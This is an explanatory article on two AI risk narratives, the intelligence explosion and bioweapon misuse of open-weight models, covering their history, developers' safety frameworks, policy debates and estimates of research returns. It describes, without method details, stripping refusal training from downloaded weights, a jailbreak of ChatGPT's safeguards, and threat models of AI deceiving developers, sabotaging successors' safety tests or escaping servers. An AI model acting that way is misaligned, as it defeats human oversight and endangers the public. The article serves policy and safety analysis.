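# The intelligence explosion and open-weight weapons proliferation: the two main risk stories behind AI policy

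## What the two risk stories are

The intelligence explosion and open-weight weapons proliferation are two accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. In the first, AI systems speed up AI research until people lose control of the result. In the second, someone uses a freely downloadable AI model to build a weapon of mass destruction, most often a biological one. Much of AI policy is based on one account or the other. Both are forecasts. No intelligence explosion has happened, and no mass-casualty attack is known to have used a weapon that AI helped to build.

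In the first story, an AI company uses its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to develop the next generation of AI. The agents write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Their successors are better at this work, so the next round goes faster. At some point the work becomes too fast for anyone to check, and people are left with systems that are far more capable than they are and that they can't reliably correct or switch off.

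The second story begins when a company publishes a capable model for anyone to download. Someone who wants to kill many people copies it to his own computer, removes the training that makes it refuse dangerous questions, and uses it as a tutor. It helps him choose a virus, find the materials, work out why an experiment failed, and plan how to release the virus. The company doesn't see any of this and can't stop it.

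### The terms

Security researchers and practitioners call this kind of account a threat model. It describes who or what causes a harm, the steps that lead to it, and what would have to be true for each step to happen. The causal pathway is the sequence of events that leads from an AI capability to the harm. Many disputes about AI risk concern the pathway rather than the capability. For example, two people can agree that a chatbot knows a lot about virology and still disagree about whether that brings a terrorist closer to a working weapon.

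A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The intelligence explosion story is about frontier models by definition, while the proliferation story can start with models slightly behind the frontier, since open-weight models usually trail the best ones.

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its job well. After that, anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and offers the model only as a service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it and modify it. The largest open-weight models are too big for an ordinary computer and need a rack of expensive chips, but users can rent such machines by the hour.

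Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and which ones remain depends on how the model is released. Filters and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy does not include them. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they are included, but a person who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

Journalists and politicians often call downloadable models "open-source", and so do some researchers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, imagine a team that decides to "open source" a system with biological research abilities. The term comes from software, where source code is the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a running program. Someone with the source code can see how the program works and rebuild it. Weights are closer to the finished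 program, because nobody can read them as instructions and most developers who publish them withhold the training data and much of the training code. Some also attach licences that forbid certain uses. A few research groups do publish everything, and their models can fairly be called open-source. The distinction makes little difference to the danger, since an attacker needs only the weights, but a law about "open-source AI" might miss most of the models its drafters had in mind.

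Automated AI research means AI systems doing the coding, experiments and design work that produce better AI systems. If it goes far enough, it could lead to an intelligence explosion. GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes this as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Progress could speed up because full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands of people who work on frontier AI research today. A developer can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side.

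*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Multiplying the two gives the equivalent of a million human researchers. Yet the paper then considers an overall speed-up of only tenfold, which would fit a decade of progress into a year, and it does not derive that figure. Much of the argument over the first story concerns the gap between a million extra workers and a research field that moves ten times faster. The September 2026 paper accepts that limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating every task, and diminishing returns to research could slow the explosion or prevent it, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

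An older phrase, "recursive self-improvement", has a similar but less precise meaning. Some writers use it whenever AI systems help build better ones, even if people still take part. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer "intelligence recursion", which they reserve for research with no humans in the loop.

### How the stories differ

The two stories differ most plainly in intent. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside sort catastrophic AI risks by cause. They class malicious use as intentional and the risk from AI systems that escape control as internal, meaning that it arises from the system itself. In the second story, a rogue actor, meaning a person or group outside state control, wants mass harm from the start. In the first story, nobody has to intend harm. The company wants a better product, and the AI system may have aims that take no account of people.

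| | Intelligence explosion | Rogue actor with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | AI agents doing research, and the developer that set them to it | One person or a small group outside state control |
| What the actor intends | The developer intends progress; the AI systems may pursue aims that nobody chose | Mass death or disruption |
| Where the danger sits | Inside a few laboratories with very large data centres | On any computer that can run the model, and then wherever the attacker does the practical work |
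| How fast it unfolds | Years of AI progress in months or less | Slowly while the attacker prepares; then, with a contagious agent, as fast as the disease spreads |
| What people could still undo | Nearly everything while they can still stop the systems; possibly nothing afterwards | Not the publication of the weights, though police, DNA suppliers and doctors can still block or blunt an attack |
| Last decision that could prevent it | Whether to let AI systems run AI research without effective human checks | For the AI developer, whether to publish the weights |

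The last row needs qualification, because publishing weights is a single act on a known date, while handing research over to machines happens gradually. A company could pass the point of no return without anyone making a recognizable decision to do so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hold that controlling the process depends on controlling its first step, and that nobody can rehearse the later steps at full scale without risking the disaster itself. They also think a society that loses control cannot go back to a safer arrangement. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports the same worry from the September 2026 paper, which is the source of the quoted phrase in the headline.

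In the second story, many developers could each release a dangerous model, and one release is enough. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside point out that the least cautious group then decides for all the others, even when most of them think the release is a mistake. Much the same is true of the first story, but fewer organisations have the computing power to take part. A government could draw up a short list of buildings where an intelligence explosion might start, but it could not list everyone who might download a model's weights.

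The two stories also partly overlap. Instead of using a weapon, a rogue actor could release an AI agent with instructions to survive and spread, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count as one route to loss of control. InfoCom lists AI-assisted pandemics among the harms that the September 2026 paper expects from an intelligence explosion too fast for society to adapt to. The two stories don't cover every risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives rivalry between states as much prominence as terrorism and loss of control.

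### The first story's history: Good's machine

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the AI industry. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it through several thinkers. In a 1949 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines above a certain level of complexity could build machines more complex than themselves, and that the process could then become "explosive". In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

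The lasting version of the idea came from the British statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The paper is usually dated 1965, the copyright date in Virginia Tech's record of a reprint.

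It follows from Good's definition that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, but not that improvements would come quickly. Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, or might have to wait for slow experiments. Good's brief argument doesn't rule out either possibility.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations tend to omit this condition; organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence before it. The same collection includes his incorrect forecast that such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Good also wrote about the dangers. Muehlhauser quotes a 1959 passage in which the outcome might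 be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and a 1970 passage on why people could not simply cut the power. Good thought the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots.

Good's idea then passed to a small circle of enthusiasts, many of them on a mailing list that began in 1991. The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took it up as a cause. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's paper and states the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It attributes the danger to a machine's indifference to people rather than to malice. The argument reached a wider public in 2014 through *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Machine Smart*, a review in Issues in Science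 and Technology, summarized the book's conclusion as a warning to be very careful about what kind of intelligent machines people build.

Good imagined one machine designing its successor, while current versions of the argument imagine a large population of copies working together. The people making the argument have also changed. According to InfoCom, Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz are among those who wrote the September 2026 paper, all in a personal capacity. Several of them can watch the automation of AI research where they work, so they are better placed than Good was to know whether it has begun, though not obviously to know where it will end.

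### The second story's history: a box of test tubes

People feared that private groups would use weapons of mass destruction before AI became a concern. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. In 2023, people began to worry that a chatbot could supply the expertise such groups lacked.

That year Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, went to the White House grounds to brief officials on AI and pandemics. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he carried a black box, slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, holding a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause the next pandemic if assembled correctly. An AI chatbot had given him the recipe. Hersman and Nelson's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) adds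 that, by his account, the chatbot also offered ideas about targets and weather.

A New York Times investigation, reprinted as The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), gives a different account of who did what. In it, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned ChatGPT and packed the tubes, and an unnamed colleague took the box to the White House. The two accounts are consistent if the colleague was Casagrande, but they leave unclear whose conversation produced the recipe. In both accounts, nobody assembled a virus. The box showed that a chatbot could name the right parts and that an expert could obtain them, but not that a novice could have done the rest.

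Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, spent much of 2023 testing models for their developers, beginning with Anthropic. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, written for a Senate forum that December, Casagrande (2023) described several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon. His team asked the models each question at least ten times. The models made mistakes and invented answers, but they got almost every question right at least some of the time. Older versions did much worse, so he expected errors to become less common. He thought the same study would probably have found the risk low a year earlier. He also wrote that the tests did not determine whether the knowledge was "enabling by itself", or whether a search engine or a library would have worked as well.

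Much of the briefing's audience has since gone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House closed the National Security Council's health security unit and removed all the staff of its pandemic preparedness office. It revived the office only when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026. Hersman and Nelson think the briefing episode left AI companies focused too narrowly on a "lone wolf virus terrorist", to the neglect of states, organised groups and chemical weapons.

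ChatGPT, the chatbot in the Times account, is a closed model, so the best-known demonstration behind the second story did not involve downloadable weights. The concern about downloadable weights rests on a further argument. A developer that learns of a dangerous answer can change its closed model for every user at once, but it cannot change copies on other people's machines. The size of that advantage depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. In 2026, nearly three years after the briefing, the Times tried a standard method of getting around ChatGPT's safeguards, and the chatbot discussed details of the same virus.

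## Why AI policy is built around these two risks

AI policy rests only partly on these two stories. All the main safety policies and laws cover biological weapons, but nearly all of them cover cyberattacks too. None lists an intelligence explosion or the release of open weights as a catastrophe in itself. Companies and lawmakers have instead written rules about separate parts of each story.

The best evidence is in the companies' safety frameworks. These are published policies that list the dangerous capabilities an AI developer tests for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. The level of ability that calls for extra precautions is called a capability threshold. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The frameworks now have some legal force.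 California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation (Stelling, Murray et al., *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which also requires a framework.

### Which risks are on the lists

The table below covers six developers, two state laws and the European code. Five of the developers' entries come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, covering Google DeepMind's models), Amazon's framework and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The entry for the Chinese developer DeepSeek comes from TechNode's account of its policy, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).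 New York's RAISE Act appears as the legislature first passed it in 2025, before the state amended it to follow California's law more closely.

| | Chemical or biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as sabotage by misaligned AI | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes | Yes, exploratory |
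| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a lower-level warning | Yes, exploratory |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Not as its own area | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek, in TechNode | Yes | Yes | Not as its own area | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight | No | Yes | No |
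| New York's RAISE Act (2025 text) | Yes | Only as a crime by an AI acting alone | No | Only as a crime by an AI acting alone | No |

All nine lists include weapons, although the usual label, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), covers more than most developers work on. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and puts biological threats first because they could do the most harm. It points out that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge, which a chatbot doesn't supply.

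Anthropic's is the only company list that omits cyberattack, probably because it sets a higher threshold. Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI counts anything that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, close to the figures in California's law. The NotPetya malware did roughly $10 billion of damage in 2017 without AI, so a cyberattack can easily meet OpenAI's threshold but might never meet Anthropic's.

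Judged by what AI models can do now, cyberattack ranks at least as high as weapons among the risks. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber ability, the top level on its scale, in its coming model Astra. In September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says the company could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model met its "high risk" threshold for either cyber or weapons. Meta rated loss of control as moderate or lower.

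Loss of control is a wider category than an intelligence explosion. An AI system could deceive its developer or escape from its servers without any speed-up in research. Anthropic therefore has a separate threshold for each. One covers AI systems that a company relies on so heavily that they could sabotage the training or safety tests of their successors. The other covers AI that can replace large teams of researchers, partly because Anthropic worries that every other threat on its list would then arrive very quickly. Amazon also lists automated AI research, but only because it could speed up work on weapons and hacking tools. It doesn't mention AI escaping human control.

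Google comes closest to an outright ranking, because it recommends a security level for a model's weights at each threshold, using a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Weapons, cyberattack and manipulation all get level "2+". A model that has substantially accelerated AI progress gets level 3, and one that could do the work of any Google team improving AI gets level 4. Google reasons that a thief with enough computing power could use this last model to reach abilities far beyond the other thresholds in a short time. The levels rank how much protection from theft a model needs, not how dangerous it is overall. Google recommends less protection for weapons partly because the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it.

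The weakest entry is manipulation, the use of AI to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Google thinks this harm builds slowly enough for society to defend itself, and OpenAI would rather watch for it after release than test for it beforehand. OpenAI may have listed it only because the law required it. The company's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out its own priorities, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not manipulation. Manipulation appears in a separate document that OpenAI wrote to satisfy Californian and European law.

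None of the lists includes open weights, because they are a way for any of the listed dangers to get past a developer's safeguards. TechNode reports that DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, has made the release of its most capable models depend on their results in each risk area. For policy purposes, the second story combines a weapons threshold with a decision about release, and most of these frameworks cover only the threshold in detail.

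### The two open letters of 2026

Each story also had its own open letter in 2026. The first came in June, from leaders of AI companies. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta. They warned that AI could seriously weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from people who would use them.

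According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Apel branży AI w sprawie broni biologicznej. "Bariery mogą ulec istotnemu osłabieniu"*, the letter called for a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This request had little to do with AI models. In the United States, order screening and customer checks were voluntary, or applied only to buyers with federal funding. President Trump had revoked the Biden order that set up a screening framework, and the White House had promised its own guidance but had not published it. Opponents of a law replied that nobody can say objectively which sequences are dangerous, and that compliance costs could hurt new firms.

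The letter is strong evidence that industry leaders take biological weapons seriously. Axios reports that almost all the AI leaders it asks in private name a deadly pathogen as their greatest fear, though Axios calls the scenario plausible rather than likely. The letter is much weaker evidence about open weights, because DNA screening would stop attackers whichever model they had used, including a closed one whose safeguards they had bypassed. Axios connects the fear to open models, but adds that frontier models are much more likely to have the computing power to create something new.

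In July, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about the speed of frontier AI development, and so about the risk of an intelligence explosion. A rule on speed is harder to write than a rule on DNA orders, because AI development has no point of sale where an inspector could check compliance.

### Why these risks and not others

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out criteria for the risks the company tracks, which should be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Few other developers are this explicit, but the criteria fit most of their choices. They also explain why job losses and the slow decay of public debate are absent. Both could do enormous harm, but neither is sudden or easy to test for in a model before release.

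Severity is the most obvious reason AI policy focuses on these two risks, but it can't be the only one. Anthropic sets its threshold for novel weapons at events at least as bad as COVID-19, and the harm from an intelligence explosion has no upper limit. Nuclear war would also be at least as bad as most engineered epidemics, yet developers spend little effort on it because AI removes few of the obstacles to building a bomb. They seem to look for terrible outcomes that only a shortage of skilled people has prevented so far. Biological weapons may fit that description, and so does an intelligence explosion if skilled researchers are what limits AI progress.

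Both stories also include a point at which someone could say no. For open weights that point is publication, though the person deciding may be in another country. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* points out that Beijing could have stopped Chinese companies from publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and concludes that officials did not see those releases as an unacceptable risk. This reason applies less well to an intelligence explosion, because safety frameworks developed around product launches and an explosion could happen inside a company before it launched anything. Amazon, for example, promises not to deploy a model that passes a threshold unless safeguards are in place, but this would not stop it from using the model in its own laboratories. Other companies have begun to cover internal use. Google requires a review before high-risk internal use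 of a model that passes its AI research thresholds, though not before further development. Anthropic reports on the risks of any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

A third reason policy focuses on these risks is that both seem testable. For weapons, the test is whether a model gives a novice real help, but developers measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Amazon with publicly available research and tools. If Amazon's "tools" include AI models, then once one dangerous open-weight model is public, the next one adds less and so looks safer.

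The tests for AI research are worse. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI were plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress and the trend pointed to still faster growth. In the company's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

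The arithmetic is clear enough, but someone still has to judge what the pace would have been without AI, and how much of any change AI caused. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In July 2026 it revised the definition again, so that the threshold is not met if other factors slow research by as much as AI speeds it up, and admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". Measurability is therefore a decent reason for the prominence of weapons in AI policy, but a poor one for that of the intelligence explosion.

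The last reason is that governments already have laws, officials and specialists for controlling weapons. States banned biological weapons by treaty in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, and much of the vocabulary of AI policy, including "proliferation", comes from arms control. The record of these treaties is mixed, though. The biological treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after signing it. The chemical treaty has inspectors who can count tanks and visit factories, but copying model weights leaves no such trace. The data centres in the intelligence explosion story are more like uranium plants, which can be inspected, but no arms treaty has ever limited how fast private companies may do research.

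Starting from a known list of risks may keep these two prominent whether or not they deserve to be. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified. The median overall score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so the individual scores may be out of date.

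### The charge of self-interest

Critics argue that leading firms talk about bioweapons and runaway AI because the resulting rules would burden their open competitors. A closed developer can meet a weapons threshold by strengthening its safeguards, while the same rule may force a developer of open-weight models to withhold its product. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to suit the company being regulated.

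The firms can reply that the rules bind them as well. California's fines apply to any large frontier developer, open or closed. Rules against an intelligence explosion would burden the leading developer most, and the plans Anthropic attaches to its automated research threshold are expensive: logs of all critical development work, defences against the best-equipped attackers in the world, and outside review. The June letter doesn't fit the charge well either, since it puts the burden on DNA sellers and one of its signatories was from Meta, for years the best-known American publisher of open weights.

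That reply is only partly convincing, because the companies wrote many of these duties themselves. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" on important points, including whether to pause development. Anthropic says that it can't commit to its own recommendations for the industry if competitors ignore them. TVN24 reports that, at about the time of the June letter, pressure from technology companies including Meta apparently helped to soften the model-testing requirements in a new executive order. The industry seems more comfortable with rules for its suppliers than for itself, although Altman was in Washington the same week to promote stricter requirements for AI developers.

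Not all the incentives favor restricting open models, either. Google allows itself to consider other companies' models when deciding whether a release is acceptable. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google's release adds little risk, so a careless open-weight competitor could reduce Google's obligations.

People with nothing to gain share the concern, which is the better answer to the charge. Kevin Esvelt, the geneticist who questioned ChatGPT about pandemic ingredients in 2023, works at a university. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year and later helped to write the September 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion. Good described such an explosion decades before any AI company existed. Not all independent scientists go so far. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the Financial Times that there are limits to computing power and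 to what AI can do alone, but also, in TVN24's account, that "we don't understand it very well". A company can profit from a warning that is true. Commercial interest might explain why companies put so much weight on the openness of a rival's model, but it doesn't explain why Esvelt worries about viruses.

### How accurate "two main" is

The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by the leading developers, finds an emerging consensus on three risks: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattack and advanced autonomous behaviour. "The two main risks" is therefore an incomplete description of what companies test for, because it leaves out cyberattack, the area in which OpenAI's models first reached the top of the company's scale.

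The intelligence explosion and open-weight weapons proliferation are the two main risk stories in the sense that they pose the hardest political choices. Governments can't act fully on either without taking something away from somebody powerful. The first raises the question of whether to slow down the industry's most valuable research, and the second whether to forbid a kind of publishing. Cyberattack, by contrast, mostly leads to demands that nearly everyone can accept, such as better defences and early access for the people who repair software.

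## How automated AI research could become an intelligence explosion

The argument for an intelligence explosion has four premises:

1. AI systems can do most or all of AI research.
2. Copies of these systems greatly enlarge the research workforce.
3. The larger workforce makes better AI systems, which then join the workforce.
4. Each round of improvement adds enough research capacity to pay for the next round, although discoveries get harder to make.

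Good took the fourth premise for granted, but most of the technical dispute is about it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the premise can fail even if AI does all the research.

The second premise is the easiest to quantify. GovAI's estimate starts with OpenAI's computing power, which is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. GovAI allows for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models, which may be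 optimistic. It also doesn't account for whether 20 million researchers would have enough useful work to do.

### Software and hardware loops

AI can improve AI through software or hardware. In the software loop, automated researchers find better algorithms, training data and code, so the same chips can run more researchers or more capable ones. If this loop is strong enough on its own, it produces a software-driven intelligence explosion, even if hardware growth doesn't speed up. In the hardware loops, AI helps design better chips or manufacture more of them.

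The software loop gets most of the attention because it is fast. A developer can put an improved model to work almost immediately, while producing and using a better chip requires factories and data centres that take years to build. But the software loop is also the least certain to keep going. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives it about a 50 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, against 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are one research group's judgements, but the order makes sense because building a second factory like the first doesn't require a new discovery.

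The loops can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors together, with higher economic output paying for more research. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. So an explosion could still happen if the software loop is weak, though it would probably be slower and involve a lot of visible construction.

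### Returns to research effort

Research in most fields gets harder over time. Chip makers and drug companies have needed far more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. AI researchers have already made some of the easy improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

The returns to research effort, written r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power, and cumulative effort is all the work people have ever put into improving it. Doubling that effort makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

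Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. What happens next depends on r:

- If r is below 1, the work gets harder faster than the workforce grows. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If r equals 1, the next doubling takes twice as much effort and the workforce is twice as large, so the pace stays the same.
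- If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and each doubling comes sooner than the last.

Small differences in r matter a lot. Suppose, for example, that AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and twice as many researchers get twice as much done in the same time. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. The workforce is also twice as large, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last (the arithmetic is the author's).

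| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | 2.38 times | 2 times | 1.59 times |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.19 times | the same | 0.79 times |
| Total time for ten doublings, if the first takes 1 | 24.6 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Total time for infinitely many doublings | infinite | infinite | 4.8 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first takes 4.5 months, GovAI's figure for the current doubling time of training efficiency, all ten take about 20 months at r = 1.5 and more than nine years at r = 0.8.

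The last row can't be literally true, because at r = 1.5 it implies that software becomes infinitely efficient after about 22 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen, and traces the error to the formula's treatment of improvement as continuous. In a real loop, an AI system has to find an improvement, test it, build it into a successor and put the successor to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. For infinitely many rounds to fit into 22 months, the generation time would have to shrink quickly towards zero. If it has any minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Software also has physical limits, so r must eventually fall below 1. The formula is useful for the first several doublings, if r stays steady for that long, but misleading after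 that.

### Estimates of r

The most widely used estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. They studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. In each subfield, they measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast the software had improved. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9.

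Other researchers have estimated both lower and higher values of r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found that AI software was probably improving faster than the number of researchers was growing, which implies an r above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* used data from computer chess, where records are unusually good. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* tried to correct for compute limits and for AI getting smarter as well as cheaper. The newest estimate is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which also collects some of the earlier figures.

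| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Forethought | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

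Nearly all the ranges include 1, so the data don't show whether r for AI research is above or below 1. The exception is the language model estimate, but its measure of research effort is poor. It is based on papers about language processing, which leave out relevant work from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique inspired by computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count might raise r, because research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies.

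Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Training efficiency roughly tripled each year, while OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it makes up about that share of research spending. These figures put r at about 0.96 (author's arithmetic). Their estimate for language models can therefore be above or below 1, depending on what they count as effort.

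Many of the estimates may be too high because computing power grew very quickly throughout the period they cover. GovAI points out that some software improvements only help at large scale. Those gains might never appear in an explosion with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

Most researchers measure how efficiently a developer can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently the developer can run it. Tadepalli therefore estimates growth in running efficiency, and finds a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year. Dividing this by growth in laboratory staff of 0.86 gives 1.07. The calculation leaves out growth in the computing power that the staff used for experiments. Counting it as Ho and Whitfill do would lower the figure to about 0.8 (author's arithmetic).

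GovAI uses Ho and Whitfill's figures for its best-known projection: after full automation, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation uses an equation that economists developed to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is research labour. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra progress comes from extra researchers working at the same time. If AI supplies all the labour, E rises in proportion to A, and r equals λ/β. GovAI averages the three subfields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take 17 months in total, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast.

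The λ of 1.40 is unusually high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while most models cap λ at 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. Lowering λ to 1 and keeping r the same doesn't change the result much, as the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months instead of 17 (author's arithmetic). A λ of 0.5 would stretch it to more than three and a half years.

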